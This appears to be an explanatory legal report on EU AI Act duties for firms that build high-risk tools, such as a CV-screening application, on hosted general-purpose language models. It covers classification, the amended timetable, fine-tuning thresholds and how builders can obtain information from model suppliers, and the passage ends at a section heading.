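# Robustness, explanation and human oversight duties for firms that build high-risk applications on general-purpose language models

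## The parties, the legal terms and an example system

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act) regulates AI systems according to the harm they can do. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools that sort job applicants, score borrowers or form part of a medical device. Anyone who sells such a system in the EU will have to show that it is accurate enough for its purpose and works reliably on messy or hostile input. The people using it must be able to understand its outputs and overrule them.

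Many firms now build high-risk applications by writing software around a general-purpose language model that another company trained and hosts. These firms are legally responsible for how the whole application behaves, although much of that behaviour comes from the model, which they cannot inspect and which the other company may replace.

### Who is who

The model supplier develops the language model and sells access to it, usually over an API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another). The builder uses the model to build a specific application. The deployer is the organisation, such as an employer or a bank, that uses the finished application in its work. The affected person is the one seeking the job or loan.

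The Act uses other words for some of these parties. Article 3, as it stands in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The supplier is therefore the provider of a model and the builder is the provider of a system, so a reader of the Act has to check each time which is meant. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also says that the two can be different companies and that duties may apply at both levels. The Act's more exact term for the builder is "downstream provider", which the table of definitions published by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur defines as a provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether its own or one obtained by contract.

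The Act does not define an affected person, but under Article 2 it applies to affected persons located in the Union. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Articles 85 and 86 let them complain to a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products already on sale) and obtain an explanation of certain individual decisions.

An organisation can be both provider and deployer. An employer that writes its own screening tool and uses it in-house holds both roles, because "putting into service" includes supply for own use. The Act covers providers wherever they are based if they place a system on the EU market or if somebody uses the system's output in the EU. A firm in Toronto that sells a hiring tool to an employer in Lyon therefore has the same duties as a competitor in Paris.

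### Models and systems

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many different systems. The legislators distinguished the two for legal certainty, as they explain in the preamble to the Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97*). A model is a component and becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface.

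The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with some independence. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface. If a builder lets its hiring tool book interviews as well as rank candidates, the tool is still an AI system under the same definitions.

The boundary between a model and a system is less clear in practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most definitions in standards and regulation back to the OECD, whose successive frameworks made the ambiguity worse, and finds that this makes it hard to settle who has which duties. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for processing inputs. A hosted language model is hard to classify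 under these definitions. The recital counts an API as one way of supplying a *model*, but the supplier's own software usually receives the request, may filter it, and sends back the reply, which already looks like a system on the paper's definition. The builder's own position hardly depends on the answer, since it adds a purpose and an interface and sells the result under its own name, and that product is a system either way.

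### The example: a tool that shortlists job applicants

The example system is a CV-screening tool that a firm of twelve people sells to employers. The firm and its tool are invented, but the design is ordinary. An employer uploads a job description and, say, 200 CVs. The tool turns each file into plain text and looks up supporting data, such as a table showing which foreign diplomas match which local ones. It then sends the hosted model one request per CV, containing the builder's written instructions (the prompt), the job description, the supporting data and the CV. The model replies with a score from 0 to 100 and two or three sentences of reasons. The tool's own code sorts the scores, cuts the list at a threshold and shows a recruiter the shortlist, with the reasons beside each name.

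The firm chose a model, wrote the code around it and set the tool's purpose, but did not train any model. Annex III of the Act lists analysing and filtering job applications as a high-risk use, so the example treats the tool as high-risk.

| Part of the tool | Who decides it | How it can alter the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Builder | Asking for "leadership" in place of "teamwork" moves different people up |
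| Retrieved data | Builder, sometimes with the employer | A diploma missing from the table can lower the score of everyone who holds it |
| Threshold | Builder sets a default, which the employer may move | Raising it from 70 to 75 removes everyone in between |
| Interface | Builder | If the screen hides candidates below the threshold, recruiters will rarely look at them |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Model supplier | With different weights, the same CV can get a different score |
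| Training data | Model supplier | Old patterns in who held which job can colour the scores |
| Release schedule | Model supplier | Scores can shift on a day the builder did not choose |

The builder can partly protect itself against the last of these by selecting a pinned version (a fixed, dated release), where the supplier offers one, instead of a name that always points to the newest release. This delays a forced change but doesn't prevent it, because the supplier decides when to retire the pinned version. The builder must then move to another model or stop selling its application.

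### What the Act requires of the system

Seven articles set out what a high-risk system must satisfy:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life and includes tests against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand.
- Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.
- Article 11 requires a technical file, complete before release and up to date afterwards, that demonstrates compliance.
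- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically in logs.
- Article 13 requires instructions for use, and enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, held consistently over the system's life.

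All seven requirements apply to the system rather than the model. Article 8 implies the reason, because compliance has to take account of the system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same weights may rank CVs for one customer and suggest recipes for another. An error rate that is acceptable for recipes could deprive a few hundred people of a job interview. Whether data is "representative" depends on the group it should represent, here the people who apply for these jobs. Oversight depends on what a recruiter sees on a screen that the model supplier did not design.

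This is a sensible place to put the duty, but it leaves the builder responsible for faults it cannot repair at the source. Recital 37 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. In the CV tool, all of these can originate in the language model's weights. The builder can measure such faults from outside and work around some of them.

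Article 10 can be awkward to apply to such a system. If a system is developed without techniques that involve training models, the article's quality criteria apply only to the testing data. The example firm trained nothing, so it would like to rely on that rule. But the supplier did train the model in the firm's system, and the wording leaves it unclear whether that training counts as part of the system's development. If it does, the firm has to vouch for data it has never seen. A cautious builder will at least make sure its own test data meet the criteria, because Article 10 covers those data on either reading.

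### Conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must establish that the system meets these requirements, through a procedure the Act calls a conformity assessment. For hiring and credit-scoring tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body involved, under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and so on) satisfies Article 17. It examines its technical file against the requirements. Then it checks that how it designed the system and how it plans to monitor it after release are consistent with that file.

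The builder then draws up an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. By making the declaration, the builder assumes responsibility for compliance. Under self-assessment, this may happen before anyone outside the firm has read the file. The builder must keep the file available for ten years after release, and an authority may demand it.

AI in a regulated product follows a different route. A medical device that contains a high-risk system, for example, goes through the assessment that medical device law already requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. This assessment may involve a notified body, an outside assessor whose competence a member state has vetted. Under either route, a substantial modification after release requires a new assessment. A substantial modification is, broadly, an unforeseen change that affects compliance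 or alters the intended purpose.

### The timetable, and why it moved

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original list of prohibited practices |
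| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model suppliers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties of Article 50 and fines for model suppliers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

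The requirements therefore apply sixteen months later than originally planned for the CV tool and twelve months later for a medical device. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. This exemption is harder to apply when the underlying model keeps changing.

The European Union's legislators gave their reasons in recitals 2 and 40. They said that technical standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Firms would have had to comply without knowing in detail what compliance required, and the legislators judged that the likely rise in costs did not justify keeping the original date. Article 6, for example, obliged the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but according to DLA Piper's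 *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a draft did not appear until 19 May.

None of these reasons involves weakening the requirements themselves. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns that the obligations are unchanged and that meeting them takes considerable time. Law firms have an interest in such warnings, but the amendments do leave Articles 9 and 11 to 15 almost unchanged, apart from a simpler documentation form for smaller companies. The new dates are also fixed. The legislators urged the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but the duties start whether or not it does. If the standards are late again, the builder will still have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy by 2 December 2027 and work out for itself what that means.

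### What already applies

Model suppliers have had duties since August 2025. Under Article 53 they must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give builders information about the model's capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate and adversarially test their models, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. All these duties concern the model in general, and none obliges the supplier to find out whether it ranks job applicants fairly.

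Builders have fewer duties for now, but some still apply. They must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, so the measures do not have to produce any particular level of knowledge. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. As worded, this covers the reasons that the CV tool writes, unless an exception for minor editing help applies. A tool sold before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Data protection law applies in full to the CVs, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

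A builder can already expect the general model documentation that Article 53 prescribes. Article 25(4), in the clean text of the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the supplier and builder to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. But that article belongs to the postponed part of the Act. For a hiring tool, it starts to apply on 2 December 2027, the day the builder's own evidence must be complete. Until then, while it is still testing and writing its file, the builder, a firm of twelve, will have to negotiate with a very large supplier for anything it needs beyond the standard documentation.

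## Deciding whether the builder is legally the provider of a high-risk system

The high-risk duties apply to a builder only if its application is high-risk and the builder counts as the application's provider. The builder has to decide both points for itself before release, and a market surveillance authority may later disagree. The decision is easy for a tool that scores job applicants, but hard for a general assistant that someone in an HR department happens to use on CVs.

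The fullest guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to a vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. As far as public reports show, the final version had not appeared by early December. It will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from it, so a builder that reaches a different answer should write down its reasons.

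### Is the purpose on the list?

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The one relevant to hiring and lending is Annex III, which names eight broad areas, including education, employment and essential services such as credit. Only the uses listed within each area qualify.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Keeping a person in the loop, such as a recruiter who always makes the final decision, does not change the classification. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter what a system is for, and that Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

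The CV tool clearly falls under point 4(a) of the annex, on recruitment and selection. The European Commission gives an almost identical example, a product that compares CVs with a job description, produces scores or labels such as "high fit", and leaves recruiters free to override them. The tool is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision, even if it does not make the decision itself.

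Lending tools are high-risk if they evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. A tool that assesses companies from their balance sheets falls outside the category, even when the owner personally backs the loan. Sole traders are harder to classify. The European Commission counts them as natural persons, but in one of its examples a tool that scores an unincorporated business is outside the category if it uses only business data. A builder may struggle to meet that condition when a trader uses the same bank account for business and personal transactions.

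The other route covers regulated products, such as medical devices. First, the AI must be a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Second, the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body, which excludes a device that its manufacturer may certify alone. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, reports that the Commission applies this definition independently of narrower definitions in product law, such as the one in the Machinery Regulation. He also notes that the 2026 amendments changed the definition, so a builder with a borderline case needs the current wording of Article 3.

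### Does an exception apply?

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it does any one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
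- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly because they take protection away from people. Each exception covers systems that do not materially influence the decision. A builder cannot create another exception by arguing that its tool is harmless.

| What the AI does | Status in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moves information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | It organises the files without judging anyone |
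| Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | The answer is "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
| Finds interview times that suit both sides | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | Exempt | The human assessments are already complete |
| Writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt | It has no meaningful influence on the application process |
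| Works out for itself which qualifications the job needs | High-risk | It affects who can succeed |
| Scores applicants' answers in an online test and ranks them | High-risk | It carries out the core of the evaluation |

A builder cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting its product into components that would be exempt on their own. Where several components together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission assesses them as one system. The step in the CV tool that converts files to plain text would be exempt if the firm sold it alone, but here it is part of a high-risk system because the scoring uses its output.

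Profiling rules out all four exceptions. The Act takes the term from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. Predicting how well someone would do a job is profiling. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it need not involve any judgement about them. The exceptions cover only systems that leave the assessment of the person to somebody else, and a profiling system makes that assessment itself. The CV tool therefore does not qualify, both because its score is more than preparation and because it profiles every applicant.

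The people profiled do not have to be the applicants. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses its exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. But the draft is inconsistent about profiling. It exempts a tool that checks an exam supervisor's suspicion of cheating by analysing a student's typing and mouse movements. That looks like an automated evaluation of one person's behaviour, which the draft defines as profiling. A builder with a similar product cannot safely rely on this example unless it is kept in the final version.

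A provider that claims an exception must still register the system in the EU database and document its assessment before release. The document must state the system's intended purpose, why the use is on the list, which exception applies and why the system does no profiling. An authority can ask for this document at any time. It can also reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

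### Who is the provider?

A builder that puts a model into its own application is the provider of a new system under Article 3. Article 25 covers firms that start from a system someone else has already put on the market. Paragraph 1(c), as it stands in the European Commission's *Article 25*, makes a firm the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. The paragraph expressly includes general-purpose systems, such as chat assistants. For example, it would apply to a consultancy that configures an ordinary chat assistant to screen CVs for its clients. Schnurr points out that the legal trigger is the new purpose, so the consultancy would be the provider even if it had not changed the assistant's code.

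The CV tool could arguably fall under Article 3 or Article 25(1)(c). Schnurr places a very similar product, which sends a job description and a batch of CVs through an API and returns a ranked shortlist, under Article 25(1)(c). But he assumes that the API gives access to a general-purpose *system*. If it gives access to a *model*, the builder has created a new system and Article 3 applies. The supplier's hosted service is hard to classify, so the builder may be unable to tell which article applies. Its duties are the same under both, but what it can demand from the supplier differs, because the original provider of a repurposed system has its own duty to cooperate unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use.

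Someone further down the chain can also replace the builder as provider. An employer that puts its own name on the CV tool becomes its provider, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently. An employer that substantially modifies the tool also becomes its provider. For products under Section A of Annex I, a manufacturer that sells an AI safety component with its product under its own name is the component's provider, even if another firm wrote the software.

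### Broadly marketed systems and disclaimers

Suppliers of general assistants seldom advertise them for hiring, but anyone can paste in two CVs and ask which candidate is better. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. The system is then high-risk, in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote such use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

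Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, welcome this as a clarification, because it had been unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk category simply by describing its product differently. But they read the passage on disclaimers more strictly than its wording supports. They say a bare disclaimer fails wherever the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, while in the draft it fails where the overall presentation provides for such uses or promotes them. The difference is large for language models, because they can easily compare CVs and hardly any disclaimer would pass the stricter test.

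The Commission's position is open to challenge. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies, from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose. The Commission's draft repeats this distinction but then uses foreseeability to widen the intended purpose. A supplier could argue in court that failing to exclude a use is not the same as intending it, but a small builder is unlikely to want to be the first to test that argument. If it sells a "writing assistant for HR teams" and its website shows the assistant comparing two candidates, it should either treat the product as high-risk or remove both the example and the feature.

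### Three hard cases

Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates systematically. Summarising CVs may just be organising information, but comparing candidates' skills and experience is much closer to evaluation, which the European Commission defines broadly enough to include qualitative judgements that appreciably influence a decision.

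If the supplier marketed the assistant for everything and excluded nothing, the draft makes the supplier the provider of a high-risk system and the employer its deployer. If the supplier excluded hiring, the employer becomes the provider if it has modified the intended purpose. An employer that gives its recruiters a shared prompt for ranking candidates has plainly chosen a new use, but this is much harder to say of an employer whose staff improvise without telling anyone. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for modification would turn a great many deployers into providers. His paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported or advised on, and they have an interest in a high threshold. But the concern is reasonable, since an ordinary employer could hardly carry out a conformity assessment of a chat assistant because one recruiter used it once.

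The answer is clearer in his university case, where lecturers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, but the European Commission exempts a comparable tool that suggests questions for a teacher to use when assessing a student's readiness for a course. Drafting an exam looks equally preparatory. The sample solutions come closer to grading because they influence what the lecturer accepts as correct, but they do not evaluate any particular student. If the use is exempt, the assistant has not become high-risk and Article 25(1)(c) does not make the university a provider. That changes if the lecturers paste in students' answers and ask for a grade that counts towards the final result.

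An agent can end up performing a listed use that neither the builder nor the employer intended. Suppose a builder sells an agent that arranges job interviews, which is an exempt task. A recruiter tells it to fill ten interview slots, but forty people have applied. The agent opens the CVs and invites the ten applicants who look strongest. It has now selected candidates, which is a listed use.

The law does not handle this case well. The European Commission would assess an agent's linked actions together, but only if they serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. Schnurr finds Article 25(1)(c) ill suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, since nobody has decided to repurpose it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may help. The builder can make drift less likely by restricting what the agent can reach. For example, a scheduling agent that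 cannot open CVs cannot pick people on their merits, and that restriction is better evidence of its purpose than a statement in the manual. AAIF's developer guide, *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, recommends reviewing the classification whenever the agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users change.

### When fine-tuning makes the builder a model provider

Some builders also fine-tune the model, changing its weights by training it further on their own examples. A builder that does enough of this becomes the provider of a general-purpose model as well, with duties under Article 53. In July 2025, European Commission guidelines set the threshold at more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

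A common rule of thumb allows a rough calculation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and its supplier trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The firm behind the CV tool fine-tunes it on three passes through 50,000 past applications of 2,000 tokens each, a total of 300 million tokens.

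| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 300 million | 1.26 × 10^20 |

The firm has used about 1/17,000 of the threshold. A builder that fine-tunes a closed model over an API usually does not know how many parameters the model has, but the parameter count appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so only the token counts matter. With 300 million tokens, the firm would exceed the threshold only if the supplier had trained the model on fewer than 900 million, and large language models are trained on trillions.

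A builder that did cross that threshold would have to document only the changes it made and the new training data. An employer that trained a model this heavily for its own hiring would have the same duty even if it kept the model in-house, because the European Commission treats internal use that affects people's rights as placing a model on the market.

Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. According to Schnurr, the guidelines' underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning on a few thousand CVs could noticeably change how a model ranks people while using far less compute than the threshold. The builder remains responsible for that change as provider of the system.

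A builder that has fine-tuned the model on 50,000 past applications can also no longer argue that only its test data must meet the quality criteria in Article 10. It has to show that those applications are relevant and sufficiently representative, and deal with any bias that earlier recruiters left in them.

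## Obtaining information and access from the model supplier

By 2 December 2027, the firm that makes the CV tool needs evidence about a model it can observe only from outside. The firm can learn a good deal by testing the model, but no test can show what data the supplier trained it on, what went wrong in other customers' applications, or when the supplier plans to change it. Three provisions of the AI Act entitle builders to such information.

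| Provision | Who owes the information | What the builder gets | Can the supplier opt out? | Applies to a hiring tool from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | Supplier of a general-purpose model | Standard documentation of the model | No, but most open-source models are exempt | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 25(2) | Original provider of a *system* that the builder has rebranded, substantially modified or repurposed | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, access for testing | Yes, by clearly ruling out high-risk use | 2 December 2027 |
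| Article 25(4) | Anyone who supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system | Whatever a written agreement specifies, which must be enough for full compliance | The text contains no opt-out | 2 December 2027 |

### The standard documentation

Article 53(1)(b), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires model suppliers to provide documentation to firms that "intend to integrate" the model into a system, so a builder can ask for it while still comparing suppliers. The documentation must give a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable the builder to comply with its duties under the Act.

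The supplier's documentation must also contain the minimum items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which are not very informative. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, and input and output formats, as well as the type and origin of the training data and how the supplier curated them. Accuracy, test results and failure modes are not on the list. A builder can argue that the general standard requires more than the list, because items such as the licence and maximum input length are not enough to understand a model's limitations. The supplier can reply that Article 53 also protects trade secrets.

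Many of the details come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that suppliers may use to show that they comply with Article 53. The Code includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as intended for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or builders. Suppliers should send builders the items marked for them without waiting for a request.

Builders get less information than the authorities do. They learn the range into which the parameter count falls, such as 100 to 500 billion, while the AI Office can ask for the exact number. They learn whether the training data came from web crawling, user data or other broad sources. But the parts of the form that cover the data's languages and regions, and any measures against bias, are only for the authorities. The firm behind the CV tool would like to know both, because it has to show that the tool treats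 a Portuguese applicant as fairly as a German one. Builders also do not learn how much training data and computing power were used, so a firm that fine-tunes the model cannot use the form to check whether it has crossed the one-third threshold.

A national authority that examines the CV tool can ask, through the AI Office, what the supplier did about bias. The builder may then have to defend its tool to officials who know more about the model than the builder does.

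According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, suppliers that have signed the Code must also publish a contact point and answer builders' requests for additional information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. This covers only information the builder needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, and trade secrets remain protected. If its supplier has signed, this is probably the best route available to a small firm in 2026, because requests can cover failure modes and test results and the supplier has a deadline to answer.

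Signatories also update the documentation when they release a new version of a model, and keep old documentation for ten years after the model's release. The builder should save its own copy of the documentation for its pinned version, since it has to keep its technical file for ten years too.

### Help from the provider of an existing system

Article 25(2) goes further than the standard documentation, but fewer builders can use it. It applies when a firm turns somebody else's system into its own high-risk system, as the consultancy did that configured a chat assistant to screen CVs. The assistant's original provider must then cooperate closely. Since the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's text of the article has listed what this includes, where relevant:

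- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The CV tool qualifies only if its hosted service counts as a system, and the firm may be unable to settle whether it does. The firm can still use the list as a starting point for negotiating a contract.

### The written agreement

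Article 25(4) covers the CV tool whether the hosted service is a model or a system. The European Union's legislators added the words "AI model" in July 2026, which removed any doubt about whether a model on its own counts as a component. The written agreement between the builder and the supplier must specify the help the builder needs to comply fully, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

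Both the builder and the supplier must conclude the written agreement, so a builder that never asks for one is also in breach. The amendments made such breaches punishable by fines. Most small firms accept a supplier's standard terms online. Those terms could serve as the written agreement if they specify the help the builder will get, but not if they cover only price, liability and acceptable use.

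Article 53 exempts suppliers of open-source models from providing the standard documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) exempts open-source tools and components from its written-agreement requirement, but expressly not general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a builder that downloads free weights from a public website to have a written agreement with the model's developer, even if the two have never been in contact.

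A similar problem arises when the builder rents the model through a cloud company, because the builder then has no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, observes that Article 25(4) refers only to agreements between the builder and each supplier. He recommends that information instead pass along the existing chain of contracts, from the developer to the cloud company and then to the builder. He concedes that the article largely does not specify what the developer would owe the cloud company. The builder's contract should therefore require the cloud company to forward the builder's questions to the developer and obtain answers.

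Trade secrets limit all of this. Article 25(5) protects intellectual property and confidential information against paragraphs 2 and 3 of the article, but does not mention paragraph 4. Paragraph 3 contains no duty to share anything, so the omission of paragraph 4 looks like a drafting slip. Suppliers will in any case point to recital 88 of the Act, which, as Schnurr notes, is meant to keep information sharing from compromising their trade secrets. The builder will have more success asking for test results and known faults than for source code or weights.

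### Whether a supplier can rule out high-risk use

If the supplier's terms forbid customers to use its model for hiring, those customers have no claim under Article 25(2). The Act does not specify whether the ban also releases the supplier from the written agreement required by Article 25(4).

Schnurr argues that a supplier's ban on high-risk use should, within limits, exempt it from Article 25(4). He would apply the provision only where the supplier has a direct contract with the builder *concerning the high-risk system*, and he treats a clear ban as evidence that no such contract exists. The ban would not protect a supplier that markets its model for high-risk uses, or that knew of the use and had accepted it. He fears that without some exemption, duties designed for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary digital services. For example, an agent may call a web search service while running,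 and its operator cannot know that the service has become part of a hiring tool.

Schnurr's paper is part of the same series by the think tank CERRE that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised on. Microsoft sells access to models, so it would benefit from an exit. Schnurr wrote the paper in June 2026, before legislators had formally adopted the amendments, and presents his view as a recommendation for how to apply the article.

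The final wording points towards a stricter reading. The legislators rewrote both paragraphs in the same regulation, kept the opt-out in one and did not add it to the other. Article 25(4) does exempt open-source tools, which suggests that the legislators would have written down any other exemption they wanted. The drafting history also supports the stricter reading. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model suppliers and to make breaches sanctionable. That change would achieve little if any supplier could avoid the duty with one line in its terms. But no recital explains the amendment, so a court would have little beyond the wording to rely on.

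Taken to its limit, though, the strict reading would oblige a supplier to help a customer break the contract between them. Article 25(4) does not force anyone to sell a model for use in hiring. The most sensible position is probably that a supplier may refuse high-risk customers, but must make an agreement with them if it knows what they are building and keeps selling to them. Schnurr's exception for known and accepted uses leads to nearly the same result. It is still disputed whether a supplier has this duty if it bans high-risk use in its standard terms but never checks what its customers do.

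The builder should therefore read the supplier's terms and acceptable use policy before it does anything else, along with those of any cloud company in between. The exact wording decides a lot:

- If the terms ban hiring uses, selling the CV tool breaches the contract and the supplier may cut off access, whatever information Article 25(4) might entitle the builder to.
- If they allow hiring uses on condition that a person reviews each decision, the supplier has set a condition for high-risk use and has not ruled it out.
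- If they do not mention such uses, the supplier has not "clearly specified" anything and cannot use the exit in Article 25(2).

In every case, the builder should describe the CV tool to the supplier in writing and ask for written consent. A supplier that has consented can hardly claim later that it did not know about the tool. The supplier may refuse, but the builder is better off learning that before it finishes its conformity assessment.

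### A request for the CV tool

On Schnurr's reading, a request is legitimate only if the builder needs the information for a specific duty under the Act, and the supplier may decline broad or speculative requests. He suggests that the more a component shapes the system's risks, the more a builder may ask about it. In the CV tool, the model itself produces the score, so the firm can justify a long request. The one below adapts his categories and ties each item to an article.

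| Subject | What the firm asks for | Needed for | When the supplier should send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How accurately the pinned version judges documents against written criteria, by which metric, and how much results vary with language, document length and repeated runs | Article 15 | On request |
| Failure triggers | Conditions that make outputs worse, such as very long CVs or tables flattened into plain text | Articles 9 and 15 | On request, and unasked when the supplier finds new ones |
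| Test scope | What the supplier tested and in which languages, whether it compared results by sex, age or ethnic origin, and whether test material was also in the training data | Articles 9 and 15 | On request |
| Training data | Languages and regions covered, and steps taken against bias | Article 10 | On request |
| Vulnerabilities | Known attacks, such as instructions hidden in a CV, and the safeguards against them | Article 15 | On request under a confidentiality agreement; new vulnerabilities and patches unasked |
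| Logs | What the supplier records about each request, how long it keeps the records and how the firm can get them | Articles 12 and 19 | On request |
| Changes | Advance notice of changes to weights, filters or default settings, and a period in which both versions are available | Articles 9, 15 and 72 | Unasked |
| Incidents | Serious incidents involving the same model in other applications, and a named contact for urgent questions | Article 73 | Unasked |
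| Test access | Enough capacity, at an agreed price, to run the firm's full test set on each version | Article 15 | Under the agreement |

Apart from the standard documentation, the Act does not require the supplier to volunteer the items marked "unasked", so the builder receives them only if the agreement says so. The builder would not know to ask about these items, such as a vulnerability it has not heard of or a content filter the supplier has just added. It may learn from a published retirement policy when a version will be withdrawn, but not what has changed in a version that is still on sale.

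Some refusals will be reasonable. Schnurr points out that a builder can in principle test the finished system itself, and he sets the minimum a supplier should provide at the relevant information the builder cannot reasonably obtain itself. A supplier may rightly reply that it has never tested its model on CVs and that the firm is better placed to do so. The firm should use its bargaining power on changes, incidents, logs and training data. If it can get only one of these, it should choose notice of changes, because otherwise its test results could go out of date without anyone at the firm noticing.

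Article 19 requires the builder to keep the logs under its control, but a firm that reaches a model over an API usually has no access to the supplier's records. It can store each request and reply, with the time. It should also ask the supplier to include the exact model version in every reply, so that it can later link an odd score to a particular release.

Schnurr proposes that when information is too sensitive to give to the builder, the supplier could show it to an authority or a trusted third party instead. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for either arrangement, because it describes the duty as owed to the builder. The third party would serve the builder better, because it could confirm in writing that the supplier had tested the model for bias in a particular way, and the builder could put that confirmation in its technical file.

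### What suppliers actually disclose

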